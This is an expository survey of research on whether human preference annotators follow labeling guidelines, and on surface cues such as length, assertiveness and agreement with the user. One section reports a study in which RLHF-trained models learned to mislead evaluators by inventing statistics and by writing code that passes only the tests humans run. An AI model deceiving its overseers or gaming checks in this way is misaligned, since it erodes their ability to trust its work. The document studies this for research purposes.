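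PKU-SafeRLHF is closer to a real test because its annotators had criteria. For safety, they had to rank an answer that posed no risk in any of 19 harm categories above one that was unsafe in at least one category. For helpfulness, they had to consider only quality, clarity and relevance. These criteria may partly explain why arbitrariness was lower on this dataset, although its pairs may also have been easier. But the test still used the borrowed principles, so it can count a label as arbitrary even when the annotator followed the criteria. If one answer is slightly clearer and the other slightly less harmful, an annotator judging only helpfulness should choose the clearer one. If GPT-4o misses the difference in clarity, the principles will favor the less harmful answer and the annotator's label will count as arbitrary.

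The borrowed list also contains principles that a developer would be unlikely to put in the same guidelines. One is that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another is that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. These principles will produce conflicts however careful the annotators are.

Real guidelines often rank their rules, and a ranking settles many conflicts. In the landlord example, if the guidelines ranked honesty about being an AI above helpfulness, A would be the correct label in the middle row. Buyl and colleagues did not study departures from such rankings. A test on ranked guidelines would leave annotators less discretion, so more of their labels could be wrong.

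Mu and colleagues provide a little evidence on annotators who worked from the written policy. These annotators had spent several months labeling similar prompts under similar instructions. They decided which kind of response the policy required for each prompt, and an automated system did the same. The annotators agreed with the system on 85% of the prompts it classified as ones the chatbot should answer, 90% of those it classified as needing a firm refusal, and 96% of those it classified as needing a gentler refusal. Because the system was sometimes wrong, these percentages don't measure how often the annotators followed the policy. They suggest that experienced annotators and a machine can disagree on which rule applies before anyone compares two answers.

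### Disobeying a rule and filling a gap

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) builds on the work of Buyl and colleagues but objects to their use of "arbitrary". It argues that if the principles clearly favor one answer and the annotator chooses the other, the annotator has misread or ignored the text. If the principles conflict or have no bearing on the choice, someone has to interpret them, which is not a failure. This is the right distinction for measuring adherence, but HH-RLHF annotators cannot have misread the principles, because nobody gave them a text to follow.

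In an OpenAI experiment, annotators ranked possible responses to users who had written about self-harm. Some favored responses that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. Mu and colleagues attribute this to underspecified instructions, which leave annotators to rely on their own biases. The annotators were presumably trying to get help to people in danger, and they didn't break a rule about the user's location, because the instructions did not cover it.

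Whether a label like this fills a gap or breaks a rule can depend on how broadly the checker reads the rules. If the guidelines contain only specific rules about tone and harmful content, they don't settle whether to prefer an answer with a US number. But if they also contain a rule to be as helpful as possible, a strict checker could say that a useless phone number violates it. Almost any poor choice can look like a violation of a few broad rules, so a test that relies on them will find fewer gaps and more violations.

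Under the guidelines in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), annotators labeling 2,000 chatbot responses had to assume that the user was in Northern America or Western Europe. This would settle the hotline question for a response with an Indian number, but not for one with a US number, because that number would be useless to a user in Paris.

Written guidelines can also omit requirements for the dataset as a whole. In the same OpenAI project, annotators had to collect a diverse set of responses to each prompt, but the instructions initially did not specify how many safe prompts should have a refusal among the bad responses. Only a third of the safe prompts had any bad example, and the first model trained on the data refused every safe request in the test set. An annotator could have followed the written instructions on every item and still contributed to this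 result.

Annotators' choices can follow a pattern even when they have to fill gaps in the guidelines. In the HH-RLHF conflicts, they tended to choose the answers favored by the principles against conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and usually rejected those favored by helpfulness and obedience to the user. This makes sense for data about avoiding harm. But they didn't follow any principle in all of its conflicts, and the figures can't show whether they were weighing the details of each case or being inconsistent.

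### Asking annotators about one rule at a time

A developer can ask annotators about each rule directly instead of inferring from their preferences whether they applied it. DeepMind did this for Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions and could cite evidence from the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", that each made sense alone. In one task, participants saw a single rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then judged whether it had. In a separate task, annotators chose the best of several responses.

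The researchers also tested whether specific rules were easier to apply than a general one. They collected 1,078 conversations in which participants tried to make an early version of the chatbot break either one specific rule or a general rule against harmful statements. For each rule, two people independently judged each conversation, and no one judged more than five rules per conversation. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) on whether the chatbot had broken any of the specific harm rules, and 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) on whether it had broken the general rule.

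Specific rules therefore made judgments more consistent, though 0.53 is still modest for yes-or-no questions about short rules. The researchers noted that annotators often lacked the knowledge or context to judge a response and that some requirements were ambiguous.

Specific rules are easier to apply than a broad one, and they also direct attention to problems that people would otherwise overlook. Participants probing the general rule seemed less likely to think of some of the specific rules, such as the one on financial advice, even though their instructions listed them as examples of harm. However, at least 19 of these participants' conversations, or about 3%, turned up harms that none of the specific rules covered.

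Sparrow's training did not reduce violations of some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested, among other reasons, that many of the annotators who chose between responses had never done the rule task and so "may unknowingly pick rule-breaking responses". This is only a hypothesis, and the researchers had also collected less data on these rules. Still, preference labels could depart from written rules simply because the annotators haven't seen the rules. Having other people judge the preferred responses against each rule would show how often annotators choose responses that break them.

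### Judging a feature and judging a violation

A check based on single rules still depends on how the question is worded. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each banned three features, such as high sugar content in the meal policy.

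The researchers tested each policy on 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people saw each item without the policy and said which of the three banned features it had. The researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of them. Another 20 people saw the policy, said whether the item violated it, and then gave their reasons. The two methods should give the same result, because an item violates the policy if it has any banned feature.

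People who judged violations directly found fewer of them. The gap averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of the meal images and 3.5% of the comments. The gap was usually larger when people disagreed about an item's features.

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some obvious explanations for the gap. It remained when they told people in the first group what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes would suit an office or a school. It also didn't matter whether people gave their reasons before or after the verdict, or whether the question was about violating the policy or complying with it. They suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because wrongly accusing someone seems worse than misdescribing a picture. Balagopalan acknowledged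 in *Study*, an MIT IMES news article, that they didn't test this explanation directly.

The participants were crowdworkers judging pictures and short comments, and nobody knows whether the gap is as large when annotators compare chatbot answers. People may well be less reluctant to mark down a chatbot than to accuse a person. But if some of this leniency carries over, it will affect any check that breaks guidelines into features. Suppose the guidelines forbid judgmental language, and the first of two answers is slightly judgmental while the second is not. A checker who looks only for judgmental language will find it in the first answer and expect a vote for the second. An annotator may notice the same language, decide it isn't bad enough to break the rule, and choose the first answer because it is more useful. The checker would count this as a departure from the guidelines, when the two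 actually disagree about how judgmental an answer must be to break the rule.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would start with the version of the guidelines that annotators had when they labeled, including any ranking of the rules. Without seeing any labels, the people who wrote the guidelines would sort pairs of answers into those the text settles and those it leaves open. The test would measure adherence only on the settled pairs and use the open ones to find where the guidelines need more text.

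Creating the pairs on purpose helps. Mu and colleagues generated sets of responses whose faults were known in advance. A set might contain a proper refusal, two refusals with a flaw such as a judgmental tone, and a response with forbidden content. Their policy ranked the proper refusal first, the flawed refusals next and the forbidden content last, so nobody had to work out the order afterwards. They used these sets to tune an automated scoring system, but the same method could supply test items for annotators. It works less well for qualities such as warmth, which are hard to add or remove precisely.

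If a model judges whether responses follow the rules, the researchers should measure its error rate on a sample that several people have checked by hand. They should word the question the same way for the model and the annotators, since asking about a feature and asking about a violation can give different results. Annotators should also be able to declare a tie and should name the rule behind each choice. A wrong label that cites the right rule suggests a misreading, while a label that cites no rule may reflect the annotator's own taste. The stated reason is not conclusive, because people can make one up after choosing.

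Finally, a second group of annotators should label the same pairs without seeing the guidelines. Many rules match what people would prefer anyway, so someone who has never read a rule against cruelty will usually choose the less cruel answer. If 86% of labels follow the rules when annotators have the guidelines and 80% do when they don't, the guidelines have had little effect. The most useful pairs are those where the rule favors one answer and the annotator would probably prefer the other.

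## Experiments on length, assertiveness and other surface cues

Researchers can easily use surface cues to make pairs in which the guidelines favor one answer and the annotator may prefer the other. They can make a wrong answer long or confident and a correct one short or hesitant, then see which one annotators choose. Ordinary preference data are less useful for this. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that people tended to choose the longer answer in Anthropic's public comparisons, but longer answers often contain more useful information. An experiment can change the length, tone or correctness of an answer while keeping the rest roughly the same.

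Even when an experiment shows that a cue changes the labels, this is evidence of poor adherence only if the guidelines rule out using that cue. Most of the annotators in these experiments were crowdworkers given short instructions, so the effects may be smaller among annotators who have spent months on one project.

### When the instructions leave room for the cue

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether people would choose a long answer with errors over a short correct one. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited the answers by hand. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained factual or language mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

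The researchers recruited 377 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who made 5,280 comparisons between versions and could declare a tie. Twenty "experts" judged 200 of the same comparisons. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not necessarily specialists in the topics.

Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one version would beat the other, with a tie counting as half a win:

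expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| Version of the answer | Rating from crowdworkers | Rating from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| About three major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

By this formula, crowdworkers would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one 58% of the time, and experts would do so 31% of the time. Among crowdworkers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding three major errors lowered it by only 66. Among experts, halving the length lowered the rating by 133 points and adding the errors lowered it by 270. The experts still rated a long answer with one minor error well above a short answer with none. However, each rating from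 the experts is based on only a few dozen comparisons, so small differences between these ratings are unreliable.

These results don't show that anyone ignored the instructions. Wu and Aji note that "the level of detail" was one of the criteria, and an answer with twice as many words will usually be more detailed. Choosing a detailed answer with serious mistakes seems like poor judgment, but it would break the instructions only if annotators had been told that accuracy outweighs detail.

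In one experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave several models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity.

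It isn't clear how much of this is due to tone. People may find an answer more assertive because it is good. The instruction to sound uncertain also raised the share of answers that refused the request from 3.5% to 24%, and annotators have good reason to score a refusal low. In any case, the annotators were free to reward confidence.

More recent work suggests that people sometimes resist surface cues. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature while keeping the content roughly the same. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and used the majority verdict.

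On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices, so people leaned slightly against them while the model favored them. People chose the flattering version about half the time, as if the flattery made no difference. Lists were an exception, since people liked them about as much as the reward models did.

Several differences may explain why these annotators were harder to sway than Wu and Aji's. They made at most three comparisons of each kind, and for most of the features they had to justify their choice in writing. They also compared two versions of the same content, which makes padding easy to notice. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the longer correct answer had room for about 50 more words of advice, and people may value information, or what looks like information, much more than length. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't plant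 factual errors, so their results can't show what annotators do when the padded answer is wrong.

### When the instructions exclude the cue

Hosking and colleagues also had crowdworkers check the answers for specific errors, which is a much better test of adherence. They listed seven kinds of error in the instructions and asked annotators to judge each one separately where possible. For factual errors, they told annotators to check each answer using Wikipedia or Google. The annotators were native English speakers with perfect approval ratings on earlier tasks. For comparison, the researchers carefully labeled a sample of 300 answers themselves.

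| Style of the answer | Share in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Share in which researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

(These figures leave out answers that refused the request.)

The researchers found more errors as the answers became more confident, while the crowdworkers reported fewer. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught no more than about 57% of the errors in the uncertain answers and 9% of those in the authoritative ones. These figures are based on the combined judgments of several crowdworkers, so individuals may have noticed errors that the majority missed.

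The error rates the researchers found are imprecise because they come from only about 60 answers per style, and the people who set the standard had also designed the experiment. But crowdworkers reported over two-thirds fewer errors in the authoritative answers than in the uncertain ones. That drop would be accurate only if the authoritative answers had far fewer errors, and the researchers' labels suggest they had more.

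Complex language didn't have the same effect on factual errors. Crowdworkers reported them in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, and the researchers also found somewhat fewer in the complex answers. Complexity did seem to matter for repetition. The researchers judged 15.2% of the complex answers to be repetitive, but the crowdworkers reported only 3.2%. The gap was similar for authoritative answers, at 10.5% and 1.2%. Noticing repetition doesn't require looking anything up, so the effort of checking facts can't be the whole explanation for what crowdworkers miss.

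A general impression of an answer may also affect judgments about its details. Hosking and colleagues tested this by showing some answers next to the wrong prompt. The instructions said to judge factual errors "regardless of what the request said", so the swap should not have affected that judgment. Annotators nevertheless reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the swapped answers. They scored the swapped answer below the other one in the pair over 97% of the time, so they noticed something was wrong, but they let it affect their ratings on unrelated criteria.

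Wu and Aji found a similar effect for length when they asked annotators to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. They defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency, and let annotators rate two answers as exactly equal in accuracy. Neither the long nor the short correct answers contained factual errors, yet the long ones had higher Elo ratings for accuracy, at 1056 against 963 among crowdworkers and 1180 against 1040 among experts. These ratings imply that crowdworkers would call the longer answer more accurate 63% of the time and experts 69%, with ties counted as half.

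The definition doesn't say that an answer with more correct facts is more accurate, though an annotator could argue that it is. This is probably the clearest example of length affecting a judgment that should have ignored it. The crowdworkers also gave short answers with several major errors an accuracy rating of 955, almost the same as the 963 for short answers with none. Asking them directly about accuracy was evidently not enough to make them find the errors.

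### When annotators check and still get it wrong

Annotators can also choose the wrong label when they seriously try to follow the instructions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether a model's work was correct, before and after the model was trained on real or simulated human feedback.

In one task, 35 freelancers read an answer to a question about a long passage, along with an argument for that answer. They had three minutes to decide which of two possible answers was right. In the other task, ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had already dropped candidates who did badly or cheated in training, and they paid more for correct verdicts.

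The standard for correctness was unusually good. For the passages, it was the answer chosen by three to five people who had no time limit. For the programs, it was a set of automated tests, 34 on average. The table shows how often annotators approved wrong work, counting only items the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Before training | After training |
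|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the model's accuracy but made its wrong answers much more convincing. The annotators' overall error rate on passages rose to 58.5% with the first training signal, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

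The annotators seemed to try at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on passages both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. A few gullible people don't seem to have caused the change, since in each version of the experiment at least 71% of annotators made more errors after the model was trained.

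The annotators were instructed to judge only whether the work was correct, not its style. In that sense, approving a wrong answer departs from the guidelines. But they were often persuaded by more than a confident tone. The trained model invented better evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. One annotator approved an answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics.

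In the programming task, the model learned to pass the kind of test that people run, so being able to run the code helped annotators less. In a pilot study, annotators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. Afterwards, its wrong programs often passed the tests that annotators wrote. One program passed all four of an annotator's tests, and the annotator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set.

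This 2024 experiment used small models. Its time limit never changed, so we can't tell from it how many of the errors people would have caught with an hour per item. When the researchers trained the model on true correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the training signal was a large part of the problem.

### The cost of checking

Surface cues probably sway annotators mainly because noticing them is much quicker than checking a fact, as in the leap-year example. But the results on repetition and swapped answers show that general impressions matter too.

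The time available in these experiments was often too short for real checking. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 per pair of answers checked, and median pay across their experiments was just over £13 an hour. That implies a little under three minutes to read a prompt and two answers, look for seven kinds of error in each answer, and search for any doubtful facts. Wu and Aji's experts took about two minutes per comparison. The passages in Wen and colleagues' experiment averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read in full. By contrast, WebGPT's annotators took about ten minutes per comparison.

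A simple model shows how checking and surface cues combine. Suppose one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and one is longer. The annotator finds the error and lets it decide the label with probability c. Otherwise, the annotator chooses the longer answer with probability b. The chance of a correct label is then:

- c + (1 − c)b if the longer answer is correct
- c + (1 − c)(1 − b) if the shorter answer is correct

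These two chances add up to 1 + c, so a researcher who tests annotators on both kinds of pair can estimate c by adding the two rates of correct labels and subtracting 1.

| Estimate from Wu and Aji's ratings, for major errors | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label when the longer answer is correct | 71% | 87% |
| Correct label when the shorter answer is correct | 42% | 69% |
| Error decides the label (c) | 13% | 56% |
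| Otherwise choose the longer answer (b) | 66% | 71% |

On this estimate, the experts liked length as much as the crowdworkers did. They did better because they based their labels on errors about four times as often. The figures are rough because they come from Elo predictions rather than direct counts. Some annotators may also have noticed an error but judged the extra detail worth more. Still, the figures suggest that a developer would gain more by getting annotators to find errors than by telling them not to favor long answers.

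Under the model, a developer needs both kinds of test item, because otherwise always picking the longer answer would earn a perfect score.

If people use length because it is easy to see, hiding it should weaken its effect. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment close to this, in which people rated the same responses as either text or audio. Length affected listeners' ratings less than readers' ratings. Listeners also tended to explain their preferences more by what would suit the user and less by the depth of the content. This fits the explanation, but a long answer also takes longer to hear, which may annoy people enough to cancel out some of its appeal.

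Finding an error can also create more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who reviewed AI-suggested labels showed a weak tendency to underreport errors, which reduced their workload. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The task wasn't preference labeling, but a preference annotator who has to justify every fault in writing has a similar reason to overlook some.

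### Asking for more detailed judgments

One possible remedy is to make annotators look for errors before they give a verdict. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had first gone through the list of errors and from people who had never seen it. For almost every kind of error, the first group's scores were more closely related to the errors annotators had reported. A checklist can therefore make errors count for more in the final verdict, but it can't do much about errors the annotator never finds. This may be why Wu and Aji's separate question about accuracy didn't help their crowdworkers.

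More detailed criteria can even make judgments less accurate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had practicing lawyers judge legal work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using different prompts to produce three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two pieces directly, they chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored pieces against detailed criteria that legal experts had written for each task, the piece intended to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time. Scoring also took more than twice as long.

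The lawyers may still have applied the criteria well, because the prompts determined which piece was supposed to be better and the criteria may have measured something else. The prompts could also have changed the work's length and presentation along with its substance. If so, the direct comparisons may have done better partly because the lawyers were free to respond to how the work looked.

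## Statistical traces of surface cues in preference datasets

Released preference datasets contain labels, in some cases well over a hundred thousand, from people comparing ordinary chatbot answers. Researchers can search these datasets for features that the guidelines never mention but that predict which answer people chose. Because the data don't come from an experiment, a feature that predicts the labels may only be correlated with what people cared about.

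### A model of the length effect

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only one more term to include length:

P(A preferred) = σ(quality difference + β × length difference)

The quality difference is how much better A is under the guidelines, and β is how much each extra word adds to A's chances of being preferred, regardless of content. If the guidelines don't mention length, β should be zero.

Suppose A is 300 words longer than the other answer but worse by 0.4 points. If length had no effect, A should win σ(−0.4), or 40% of the time. If annotators in effect give A 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, it gains 0.6 points and wins σ(−0.4 + 0.6), or 55% of the time.

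A researcher who sees only the 55% win rate can't tell whether the answer was worse but had a length effect of 0.6, or was 0.2 points better with no length effect. Preference datasets record which answer won and how long each one was, but not the difference in quality, so a regression on length alone measures the length effect plus any real quality that tends to come with length.

### How often the longer answer wins

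Saito and colleagues noticed that people tended to choose longer answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) later measured this tendency by testing how well simple rules predict the labels. One rule picks the longer answer and makes no choice when the lengths are equal or fall outside a range where length seemed informative. The paper also tested this rule on MT-Bench, a set of about 3,300 comparisons between answers from six models.

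| Dataset | Who labeled it | Pairs on which the rule chose | Choices that matched the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 88.5% | 52.4% |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students with relevant expertise | 95.3% | 70.0% |

The HH-RLHF figure comes from roughly 15,000 pairs, so chance can't explain the excess over 50%, but the excess is very small. The other rules, based on features such as readability, vocabulary, sentiment and offensive words, did not do much better, and none was right on more than 60% of its choices.

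Under the model, 52.4% corresponds to a lead of about 0.09 points for the longer answer, and 70.0% to a lead of about 0.85. Differences in quality could explain much of the larger lead, because the MT-Bench answers came from models as different as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the better models may also have written more.

A weak overall pattern can also hide a stronger length effect. Suppose the longer answer is 2 points better in half of the pairs and 2 points worse in the other half. With a length effect of 0.6, the longer answer wins 93% of the time in the first half and 20% in the second, an average of 56%. If the answers were equally good, the same length effect would give 65%. The HH-RLHF result therefore doesn't rule out that length matters a good deal in close comparisons.

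### Agreement with the user's beliefs

Cues other than length take some interpretation to measure. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues labeled features of the responses in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, including whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They then used Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the odds that annotators prefer a response, holding the other features constant.

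The regression, which used a list of features that people can read, correctly predicted 71.3% of the labels it had not seen. A 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic trained on the same data predicted about as many (around 72%). All else being equal, a response was somewhat more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and it was also more likely to be chosen if it was truthful.

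Agreement with users raises the same problem as length, because it is often correct. Anthropic had told its annotators that lying isn't helpful, so a vote for a response that endorses a user's belief would go against the instructions only if the belief is false. Including truthfulness in the regression helps separate the two cases, but only as far as the truthfulness labels are right.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounts more directly for whether the user's claim is valid, using HH-RLHF and two other datasets. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Much of the original finding seems to reflect annotators choosing responses that agreed with a user who was right. The preference for agreement also varied with the dataset and the subject, so some of it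 may still be flattery.

### Recovering criteria from the labels

A regression like this can only test features that somebody chose to include. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the features instead. The model sees two answers and a label showing which one people preferred, and suggests principles that would explain the choice. An algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the researchers count how often the resulting choice matches the label.

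To look for biases, the study generated 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, selected the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons from three datasets. AlpacaEval is a small set for evaluating models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between two answers. PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics with people from many backgrounds. In the table, the first figure is how often the answer that fits the principle won, and the figure in brackets is the share of pairs that the model classified as relevant to the principle.

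| The answer… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is too long | 52.2% (80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| has redundant content | Too few pairs | 39.7% (12.8%) | 35.1% (3.0%) |
| uses a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| takes a firm, unqualified position | 58.6% (10.8%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 49.1% (31.2%) |
| puts neutrality ahead of information | Too few pairs | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

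The top row overstates people's preference for overly long answers. It is hard to believe that 97% of Chatbot Arena pairs contain one, so the model was probably just selecting the longer answer in each pair. When the principle was about redundancy, people usually chose the less redundant answer. This suggests that they like longer answers for the content and not for the padding, although the redundancy figures cover far fewer pairs. People favored lists in every dataset, but PRISM's annotators liked neutral answers while Chatbot Arena's visitors did not.

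*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), by the same first author, examines the same question, this time with a fixed list of traits and a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging which answer shows more of each trait. Its strength measure is in effect the share of all pairs in which the answer with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost.

In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) had the highest strengths, followed by factual correctness (0.11) and confidence (0.10). Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05. If nearly every pair has one answer that is more verbose, a strength of 0.16 means the more verbose answer wins about 58% of the time, close to the earlier result of 57.1%. PRISM's annotators had similar tastes in verbosity, confidence and correctness but preferred a more polite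 and less casual tone.

Findeis and colleagues also analyzed MultiPref, in which two experts and two non-experts labeled each of 10,000 comparisons. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. The gap is more informative than either figure alone because both groups judged the same answers, so any real link between length and quality was the same for both. Either the non-experts gave length too much weight, or the experts gave useful detail too little. The researchers suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. That would fit Wu and Aji's experiment, in which crowdworkers missed many errors that the more educated group caught.

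A third method, from *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), learns features from the answers themselves, without a list of traits or a model's guesses about why people chose an answer. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, breaks this difference down into a few features out of a possible 32. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the difference in word count stays the same.

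They applied this to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the larger effects in five of them. An effect of +20 points means that an answer with the feature beats one without it about 60% of the time.

| Dataset | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14); direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
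| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgment (+44) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14); definitive opinions (−8) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A verbose, reflective essay instead of a concise answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34); a brief reply without explanation (−28) |

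The other two datasets are a mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models and a collection of Reddit comments ranked by votes. Reddit users tended to like slang and definitive answers.

These features captured 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance on Chatbot Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. One reason may be that the method uses only the answers, not the user's prompt. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, adding information about how the prompt and answer relate noticeably improved predictions. Whether an answer matches the user's beliefs is one such relation, so the method could easily miss the pattern that Sharma and colleagues found.

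### Comparing the recovered criteria with the guidelines

Very few of these datasets came with guidelines on which answer to prefer. PKU-SafeRLHF is the best case, with harm categories for safety and criteria of quality, clarity and relevance for helpfulness. The largest recovered effect, against fulfilling harmful requests, matches the safety criteria. The criteria don't mention length, but a brief reply without explanation may well be of lower quality. The preference for a verbose essay over a concise, direct answer is harder to justify by clarity or relevance, though this effect is much smaller.

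The instructions for HH-RLHF were much looser. Findeis and colleagues ran a small test on this dataset. They recovered principles against promoting illegal acts from the harmlessness labels, and principles about a helpful tone and engaging the user from the helpfulness labels. Both sets are reasonable readings of the instructions.

Some of the features that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF fit the labeling instructions less well. Annotators marked down responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, although expressing uncertainty is sometimes the honest response. Because the feature combines honest doubt with evasion, we can't tell from it which of these annotators disliked. Responses that ended with a generic question such as "Anything else?" gained 8 points. This looks like a surface cue, since the question adds nothing to the answer, but annotators who could define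 helpfulness for themselves could count it as good service.

According to Movva and colleagues, PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instruction, to start "values-guided" conversations with the model. This guided what people talked about but didn't tell them which answers to prefer. The features recovered from the two datasets still differed greatly, probably because the answers did. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, which varied in tone and in how often they refused. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers that expressed diverse values. Labels can reveal a preference for a feature only if the answers differ in that feature, so a cue may seem absent from a dataset because the answers didn't vary in it.

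Neither Chatbot Arena nor Reddit gives voters a written standard for what makes an answer better. Visitors to Chatbot Arena usually chose an answer with toxic or sexual content over a refusal. A developer might not want to train on those votes, but they don't break any guidelines. The analyses of MultiPref, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval don't compare their results with written instructions, so they show what people preferred but not whether people followed instructions.

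### Separating length from quality

Even where guidelines exist, annotators can follow them and still produce a correlation with a surface cue. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability often lost, apparently because they were irrelevant rather than because annotators were hostile to environmentalism. Most of the annotators (75%) described themselves as center or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the request. For instance, one answer told a beginner who asked for help building a website to consider its environmental impact first. Similarly, a preference for longer answers could be a preference for complete ones.

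One way to test this is with matched pairs, which are alike in quality but differ in length. With no quality difference, the length effect is easy to calculate from the model. If the longer answer wins 65% of the time, the effect is 0.6. However, somebody has to decide which answers are equally good, and preference datasets seldom include that judgment. Researchers can create matched pairs by rewriting answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, but then they are running an experiment and no longer studying the original labels. Also, if two answers are equally good by the guidelines, choosing the longer one doesn't violate them. Matched pairs can therefore show that annotators respond to length, but not whether they would let it override a rule.

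Length controls are easier to apply to existing data. Movva and colleagues held the difference in word count constant, so the 19-point advantage of headings, lists and bold text on Chatbot Arena can't be due only to formatted answers being longer. But a length control doesn't show whether the effect of length itself is legitimate. It can also remove part of what a careful annotator ought to reward, because useful detail makes answers longer.

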